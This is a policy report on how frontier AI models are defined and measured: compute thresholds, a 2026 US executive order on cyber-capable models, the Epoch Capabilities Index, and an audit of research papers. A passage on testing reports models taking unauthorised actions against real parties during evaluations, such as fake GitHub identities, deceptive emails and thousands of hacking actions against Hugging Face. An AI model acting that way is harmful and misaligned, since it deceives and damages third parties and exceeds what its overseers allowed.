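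Open-weight models let researchers estimate how much progress happens outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for closed models, particularly if a limit on loss pushed developers to work harder on everything else.

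This shows that pretraining is an incomplete guide to capability, but it is weaker evidence against the legal thresholds, which cover more than pretraining. California and New York explicitly include reinforcement learning, and the EU counts the cumulative compute used for training. If o3's extra ability came from a large amount of additional compute, a legal count would have included at least some of it. OpenAI's chart does not show training compute, so it cannot settle where the extra ability came from. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis.

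The missing figures would be particularly useful for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. If OpenAI's training compute did not grow correspondingly faster, better methods or data must account for much of the acceleration.

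A newer and stronger flagship model can be trained with less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 was. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI could outperform GPT-4.5 with fewer operations by putting more effort into the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI thinks timing was part of the reason, because extending that later training is slow and difficult, especially on larger models, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

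IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on the day Kaplan's article appeared. It is the strongest evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold, because the models below it include some that advanced the frontier. Those models are not frontier models under Californian law and will not be under New York's. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

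SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report serious incidents involving models below the 10²⁶ threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules.

The disclosure also casts some doubt on forecasts like Kumar and Manning's. Counts of models above a threshold rely on outside estimates when developers don't publish compute figures, and McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. If other companies have become similarly efficient, fewer than 81 models may exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

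### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. They argue that a developer can estimate compute before training, when no capability score exists, and that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. The EU's recitals reflect this view by describing the threshold as a starting point that benchmarks should supplement.

Loss could not easily replace training compute as the legal threshold. A developer can measure it only after pretraining, and the result depends on the test text. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761 on OpenAI's code and Claude Fable 5.2's is 0.237 on Anthropic's measure, so the two numbers don't show which model is better. Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make it look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining, without harming the finished product and without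 customers noticing.

A compute total is harder, but not impossible, to disguise. Kaplan points out that developers also use large amounts of compute to run experiments and generate synthetic training data. If a law doesn't count this work, a developer can lower its total by shifting operations from the training run to the preparations for it.

For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because a second stage can exempt the harmless one. The EU's rules fit this reasoning fairly well, because their threshold is low, a provider can contest its model's classification, and the Commission can add models that the threshold misses. California and New York set a high threshold and have no second stage, so McCandlish's disclosure is a much bigger problem for them.

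Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes it. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundred times below the compute of leading models, which he puts at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers. Anthropic's figures contradict the hundredfold gap for most of its own 2026 models. The concern about smaller developers is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would spare small companies the heaviest duties.

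Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would still have excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as fast as MIRI estimates, this tenfold reduction would offset less than a year of progress. Of the three laws, only the EU's lets officials classify an individual model by its capabilities, regardless of its training compute.

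## The June 2026 US executive order on frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, classifies models by their hacking ability and does not mention training compute. A model that exceeds a classified threshold on the government's own tests becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks to examine it before other outsiders get access.

The order followed alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that federal officials became frightened when Anthropic restricted the model in April, and that the White House then reversed course and backed some safety measures. The Biden administration's 2023 order had instead relied on compute. According to Maldonado, it was the first to use the 10²⁶ compute threshold, which no model on the market had reached at the time. Trump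 revoked that order on his first day back in office.

### What the order covers and what follows

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold for labeling a model a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify any tests or scores. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to legislators that the order doesn't define the term.

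The order considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Because the order refers to AI models in general, a narrow system built only to find software flaws could qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's rule would exclude that system because it is not general-purpose.

The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting classified government systems. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Read strictly, the order lets the director choose only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also giving the director the final decision on each model.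 This seems reasonable, since the order names nobody else to apply the threshold.

The same section required a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies for the label. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the order's text, this period comes before release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets the model, though press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before release. With a model like Mythos Preview, the government would have had access before the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic gave access to.

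The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The label therefore serves partly to get strong models to defenders before attackers have similar ones.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and it rules out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence. A developer that disagrees with its classification has no right of appeal, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. In the EU, a provider can contest its classification with the Commission.

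### Testing a model instead of counting operations

Unlike compute, hacking ability cannot be measured until there is a model to test. Officials lengthened the wait in August by encouraging companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an account of a White House meeting on 4 August. A late test is more accurate because it includes the effect of reinforcement learning, but the developer learns its model's classification only after paying for nearly all of the training. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be a serious drawback in a law with fines.

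A test can detect an ability however the model acquired it. Maldonado lists several ways to derive a small model from a large one, such as distillation (training it on the larger model's outputs) and pruning (removing some of the weights). The small model keeps much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A compute threshold can miss such a model, and it also doesn't count the operations that reasoning models perform for each answer.

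Testing for one kind of danger can also rank models differently from testing their overall ability. Suppose one model is excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at law, medicine and mathematics, and another is better at everything except hacking. The executive order might cover only the first, although most people would call the second the frontier model. This suits an agency worried about cyberattacks, but it makes the label a poor guide to which models are best overall.

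Results also depend on the test's setup. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards turned off. Such a test measures what the underlying model can do, which may be more than customers can do with the safeguards on. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so both might exceed a threshold when tested with safeguards off, while only Mythos did with them on. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA should test models with safeguards on or off.

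Classifying models by testing them is also more dangerous than classifying them by calculation. During the institute's evaluations, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during safety testing. In OpenAI's case, two models carried out 17,600 hacking actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face's own analysis, cited in the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

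The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, and a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it. If a developer doesn't plan to release a model, as with Anthropic's "Model 2", the 30-day period has no date to count back from. The developer could still ask the government for a classification, but the order doesn't require it to.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

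The agencies met their 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day, officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so public knowledge of it comes from what people remember.

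According to Axios' sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A month later, the definition was still unsettled. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September quotes a source as saying that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean".

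If these accounts are right, the order requires only enough cyber capability, while the framework also requires the model to be state of the art. A model that could do serious damage but was well behind the leaders might meet the NSA's threshold and still not be reviewed. A model must meet all three of the framework's conditions, but only one of the Frontier Model Forum's two tests. Perhaps the NSA's classified tests are meant to determine both whether a model is capable enough and whether it is state of the art, but the reports don't explain how the threshold and the three conditions fit together.

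The closed-source condition makes the label depend on access as well as capability. Before release, only the developer has a model's weights, so the condition presumably concerns what the developer plans to do with them. Two equally capable models could then be classified differently because one company intends to publish its weights and the other doesn't. Amazon's Ergo, a frontier model under the Forum's rule, would be outside the framework no matter how well it could hack.

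It is strange for a security policy to exclude open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release would be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The best explanation is that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and "China doesn't care about that", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But this doesn't explain why the framework also excludes American open-weight models. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. These models trail closed ones at hacking, so officials have some time to decide.

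Nolan writes that companies that publish weights face fewer obstacles than the leading closed laboratories, which could help them catch up, but that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has examined. Nolan also writes that some open-weight developers are unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

During the review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

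The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in Lawfare, listed the models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. By then the White House and leading companies had released a different document, a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

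The government does not appear to have named any model it has designated. OpenAI's Astra is a likely candidate because it was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk, but nobody outside the process knows how that level compares with the NSA's threshold.

### The case for a changing definition

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that a legal definition should be based on capabilities and change as they do. Like Kumar and Manning, she expects a fixed compute threshold to cover more and more models. She cites Epoch AI's projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Illinois has nevertheless adopted this threshold, and a draft federal bill would too. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, write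 a definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly.

The executive order partly achieves this. The agencies have to maintain their tests as well as develop them, and nothing in the text stops them from moving the threshold without a new law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says a government benchmark that can detect dangerous capabilities is a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. But Maldonado is concerned about more than hacking, and wants the definition to reflect every capability relevant to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. She doesn't explain how a developer could predict, before training a model, whether a changing definition would include it.

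### Secret tests and public rules

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and some of the questions might help attackers. A company that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Few of the critics dispute this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

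That distinction seems right. The list of eligible models, the steps of the review and the criteria for trusted partners would be of little use to an attacker. Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document is still changing. But a government can publish a document and revise it later, as the EU can with its threshold.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework, though they accepted that parts of it might have to stay confidential. Their main worry about competition was that rules known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies' models. Secrecy may also undermine the scheme, since companies that have not seen the framework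 may decline to take part, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain the framework and the names of the participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

Publishing the procedure would not let outsiders check the test results. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the public could not know. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.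 This would make errors less likely, but the public would still have to trust assessors who work in secret.

How much the secrecy matters depends on whether the framework is really voluntary. In June, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the government banned foreigners from using it (Brennan Center, 2026). The ban used export-control law and was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Companies will consider both cases when deciding whether to submit their next models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary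 "in name only".

Both interventions came before the framework, and they are also a reason to have one, because a known test and a fixed review period would be better for developers than a sudden ban after release. But a developer can plan for the test only if it knows roughly which models qualify, and the companies that were not at the August meeting have no official definition to consult.

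## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a measure of distance from the frontier

The NSA's threshold is secret, but Epoch AI publishes the scores in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the method used to calculate them. Anyone can therefore calculate how far a model was from the frontier on a given date. On 1 September 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, and the open-weight Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind.

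### From patchy results to one scale

No benchmark covers every model, because testers rarely run old models on new tests, and the tests that separated models in 2023 are now too easy. A plain average would penalise models that were tested on harder benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, avoids this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. If several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their results show which one is harder, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

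Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is about 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%.

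The index reverses this calculation to estimate a model's ECI from its benchmark scores. A model whose only score was 72% on ARC-AGI would have an ECI of about 150, as would a model whose only score was 59% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI estimate would be more precise because scores on that benchmark rise more steeply with ECI. Three lucky percentage points would add about 0.7 to the first model's ECI and 1.6 to the second's. But a steep benchmark is useful over a narrower range. Going from 20% to 80% takes only 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, compared with 35 on WeirdML.

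Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them from the same data as the capabilities. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or training compute. By September 2026 the data covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and faulty questions before fitting. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about 25%, so Epoch AI rescales scores so that this level becomes zero, and a score of 70% becomes 60%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers. A perfect model could score only 57%, so a score of 40% becomes 70%.

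Many models can run at several levels of effort. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's highest score at any setting, because it wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do. GPT-5.5 therefore has one ECI score, and a customer who runs it at low effort to save money should expect weaker performance than that score suggests. The best setting can also differ between benchmarks, so an ECI score may combine results that no single setting would reproduce.

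A model needs at least four benchmark scores to enter the index. Under the current method, those four must also fall between 10% and 90% after the adjustments, because a score near either end gives little information about how capable the model is.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and the scale has no maximum. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

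The fit gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI reports the mean as the score and the 5th to 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. It had switched to a Bayesian method for this by November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) explains that it switched because the new method justifies the intervals better. The two anchor models have no interval because every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

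### Reading a tier from the scores

A model's distance from the frontier is the highest score on the chosen date minus the model's score. The model is classified by comparing this gap with the uncertainty. The table shows this comparison for 1 September 2026, using scores and intervals from Epoch AI. The intervals come from the older method, which refitted the index to resampled data.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Points behind the leader |
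|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 150.5 | 149.0 to 152.0 | 12.0 |

Kimi K2.7 Code was clearly behind, with the top of its interval seven points below the bottom of Fable 5's. The 12-point gap is about ten months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. This roughly matches the release dates, since Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to exceed Kimi K2.7 Code's score, nine and a half months before the date of the table.

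Epoch AI found almost the same gap in an earlier analysis of models released up to June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3) and Kimi K2.7 Code had 150.1 (147.2 to 156.3). The two were 11.2 points apart, as they were in September, and their intervals did not overlap either time. The June intervals were much wider, probably because they included uncertainty about the scale itself. Even GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition, had an interval of 147.3 to 156.3.

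The order at the top is less certain. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the June figures and 0.8 points ahead in September, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift every score slightly. Differences this small don't justify calling one model frontier and the other trailing.

A rule that put every model whose interval overlaps the leader's in the frontier tier would favour models with sparse or inconsistent results. On 1 September, it would have added ten models to the tier alongside Fable 5. GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, would have qualified only because Epoch AI's estimate for it is less precise, while Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored slightly higher, would not have qualified. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is an extreme case. Its interval ran from 140.5 to 157.8 when the leader, GPT-5, was at 150, so it could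 have been nine points behind GPT-5 or almost eight ahead.

A fixed cut-off has a different problem, which is that it can separate models with nearly equal scores. If the frontier tier ended five points below the leader, it would include Claude Opus 4.8 and exclude Kimi K3, although only 0.4 points separate them and their intervals are nearly the same. A few new benchmark results could easily reverse their order, so a boundary between them would be arbitrary.

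But two models with overlapping intervals are not necessarily equal. If each 90% interval extends three points either way, the intervals overlap until the models are six points apart. If the errors are independent, however, a 90% interval on the difference excludes zero once the gap reaches about 4.2 points. Estimating the difference directly is therefore better, and Barry lists the ability to do this as an advantage of the Bayesian method. The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of scores, and one can count how often one model scores higher than the other. A tier could then consist of all models with, say, at least a 10% chance of being as good as the leader. The 10% threshold would still be a choice, but it would have a clear meaning.

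### How fast the frontier moves

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's September analysis, the highest ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Both estimates come from straight lines fitted to the models that were the best of their kind at release, 13 with reasoning (up to Claude Fable 5) and 10 without (from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5).

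In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated when the pace changed by fitting two connected lines to the scores of the leading models up to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. In the best fit, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% intervals for the two rates, 6 to 11 and 13 to 18, don't overlap, so the acceleration is probably real.

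The date of the acceleration is less certain. Its interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the first reasoning models came out. This may be a side effect of requiring the two lines to meet. The September analysis has no such requirement, and its line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the other line. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, two connected lines could fit it only by bending before the jump.

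Whether there has been a second acceleration depends on which company's models are considered. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. In this account, each company roughly doubled its pace once and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, so the overall frontier did not speed up twice. Epoch AI's September scores fit this fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, then by about 23 points a year up to Fable 5. The second figure covers only six and a half months, so it could easily be too high.

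The overall frontier was still close to its old trend in October. Epoch AI had projected a score of about 167 for late that month, with a 90% interval of 164 to 173, and the leaders scored 169. On 1 September the top score had been almost three points below the trend. Epoch AI's refits may explain part of the rise relative to the trend, because they also raised older models' scores. So far, the ECI does not clearly show a sharp acceleration like the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February.

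If the frontier rises 14 points a year, a model that equals the leader at release will be five points behind after about four months and ten points behind after about nine. These times are averages, since the frontier moves in steps. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. As of June 2026, the second-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median was about seven weeks.

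Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In its September figures, Claude 3 Opus is 0.3 points above GPT-4, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If a new leader's uncertainty interval had to be entirely above GPT-4's, GPT-4 would have led for 548 days instead of 352, until o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024. Someone who wanted stable tiers might prefer this stricter rule, but a model could then remain the leader for months after a slightly better one came out.

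### Google's changing position

Google has moved in and out of the lead. In the September figures, Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025 and lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points behind the leader when it came out in February 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Google's best model was 7.9 points behind.

Gemini 4 Argon closed much of Google's gap to the frontier. Google gave it to partners on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 166 on the index, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 168. Google was three points behind the leaders, its closest since February. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, had scored 157.

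Argon's three-point gap from the frontier is equal to about 11 weeks of progress at the usual pace. The gap is also about half the width of a typical uncertainty interval for a leading model in September, so Argon could reasonably be classified as either frontier or trailing frontier. It would count as frontier if the rule allowed a gap of up to five points, but not if the limit were two.

The leaders had changed again by November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named those two models as the top two on the index. Unless a refit lowered the scores of the October leaders, Argon has been at least three points behind since then, although it has not become any worse. A ten-point rule would still put it in the frontier tier, but a narrow rule could have moved it out within weeks of its release.

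Google's low position in the middle of the year may partly reflect its release schedule. Every Gemini model that Epoch AI lists between Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1 September is a smaller, cheaper Flash or Flash-Lite version. Anyone who used the index to judge Google in July was comparing its small models and a flagship from February with its competitors' newest flagships. The ECI is a better guide to the capabilities of released models than to what a company is able to build.

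According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the original paper on the index, and some of the company's safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and describes it as independent. There is little reason to suspect bias in the Argon score, because the fit doesn't use the developer's name and the results have hardly been favorable to Google in 2026.

### How well the scores hold up

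The rankings are fairly stable. When Epoch AI refitted the index with older and more sparsely tested models for its analysis of the April 2024 bend, Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd, and only one other model moved more than one place. Anthropic's own version of the index also gives similar scores, with o1 and o3 within two points of Epoch AI's September figures.

The scores are less stable than the rankings. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October their scores were 169 and 166. The gap was two points at first and three later, but subtracting Fable 5.1's earlier score from Astra's later one would give five. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same version of the index.

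Developers can also train their models to do well on known benchmarks, which would raise their ECI scores without improving their other work as much. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, the gap between open-weight and closed models is wider than the index indicates, and a model like Kimi K3 might be further from the frontier than its score implies.

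Selective reporting, in which developers publish their good results and leave out the bad ones, is a smaller concern because Epoch AI runs many tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which publish both. It relies on developers' figures mostly for old benchmarks, such as GSM8K and MMLU, which hardly distinguish current models.

A specialised model can score low on the ECI even if it excels in its own field. For example, a model that proves theorems very well but fails at everyday computer tasks would get a middling score, and a rule based on the gap to the leading model would classify it as trailing. That classification is defensible if "frontier" is meant to describe general-purpose models, but not if the label is meant to identify models with dangerous skills.

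### When one number hides an uneven model

General-purpose models are also better at some tasks than others, but the formula can't represent this because it gives each model a single capability value. Suppose one model scores 80% on one benchmark and 40% on another, a second model does the reverse, and the two benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and amount of noise. Both models get the same ECI, and the fit treats the differences between their scores as noise.

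The VANTAGE-Bench results on images and video are a real example of this, since open-weight models led at locating objects but trailed at tracking them. A company that counts stock from photographs might therefore do best with an open-weight model, while one that tracks vehicles on video would probably do better with a closed one. Neither company could learn this from the ECI, which did not include VANTAGE-Bench in September. Adding the benchmark would not help much, because a single score would still average the two skills.

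Epoch AI partly answers the objection with separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These use the same scale as the general index, so a mathematics score of 160 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. Under a two-point rule, Astra would have been a frontier model overall and a trailing one in software engineering.

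These separate scores rest on less evidence, because a model needs informative results on only two benchmarks in a field to get one. There are no separate scores for skills such as interpreting video. The scores also cannot correct for anything that benchmarks in general fail to measure. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the ECI.

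## An audit of 18,574 papers that tested language models

Researchers who test language models often choose ones well behind the frontier, and many then draw conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), first published in May and revised in September, used the ECI to measure the gap. It found that the median paper tested a model about ten points below the best one available at the time, though that number depends heavily on guesses about when the tests took place.

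### How the audit measured the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to 1 April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Llama". The search returned 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the records by title and abstract, and kept papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The 18,574 papers that qualified cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, plus a large group of other subjects. The search missed many more, finding only about 60% of the relevant papers in two related subject areas, though the missing ones did not seem any closer to the frontier.

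The frontier on a given date is the model with the highest ECI score among those publicly or commercially available that day. A paper's gap is the frontier model's score minus the score of the strongest model the paper tested. Using the strongest model favors papers that tested several. Using the weakest model with an ECI score instead would raise the median gap from 10.45 points to 14.01. Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers, and nearly all the others listed no model with an ECI score.

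The calculation also needs the date of the test, which most papers leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers and found a usable date in 872. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, roughly the usual time between submission and publication. If the model was released after that assumed date, they used its release date instead.

Suppose a paper published on 15 April 2025 tested the first version of GPT-4o, which scores 128.8 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The rule dates the test to 17 October 2024, when o1-mini led with 136.6, so the gap is 7.8 points. If the researchers had run the test on 1 June 2024, GPT-4o would have been the frontier model and the gap would be zero. If they had run it on the day of publication, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have led with 144.6 and the gap would be 15.8.

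### Old models, smaller siblings and unreported settings

A paper can fall behind because its model is old. The original GPT-4 led the field in 2023, but in January 2026 it was 28.9 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. It was still the second most common model among the 2026 papers in the audit, after GPT-4o.

A paper can also fall behind the frontier because the researchers chose a smaller sibling of a model they could have used. Gringras and Salahshoor count a stronger model as an available sibling if it belongs to the same family, came out within 90 days of the tested model and was public when the test was run. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the same day in February 2024. Opus was then the frontier model, so a test of Sonnet that March was 6.7 points behind, entirely because of the choice of sibling.

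The rest of the shortfall comes from settings that papers don't report. Claude Opus 4 can answer directly or reason at length first, so a reader who knows only the model's name can't tell which mode produced the results. Gringras and Salahshoor measure this part by how often papers report their settings, not in ECI points. Because an ECI score reflects a model's best results at any setting, a paper that tested the frontier model with reasoning switched off would still have a gap of zero. The ten-point median therefore excludes any loss in performance from poor settings.

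That handicap can be large enough to change a model's apparent tier. In July 2025, Alibaba released reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day. Epoch AI scores them at 144.8 and 139.0, a difference of about five months of progress at the frontier. An incomplete model name can obscure a larger difference in scores. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, so a paper that named only "GPT-5.5" could mean a model three points behind that spring's leader or one that the frontier had passed 13 months before its release.

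Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate a much bigger effect with SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark. They start with Claude Opus 4.6, which solves 80.8% of the problems, and apply nine downgrades, such as taking away its tools, that together lower the score to 9.9%. This is weak evidence about settings, because only three of the nine steps come from results on SWE-bench Verified, and those three also replace the model with an older one. The other six are estimates based on different tests.

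### Twelve points as one generation

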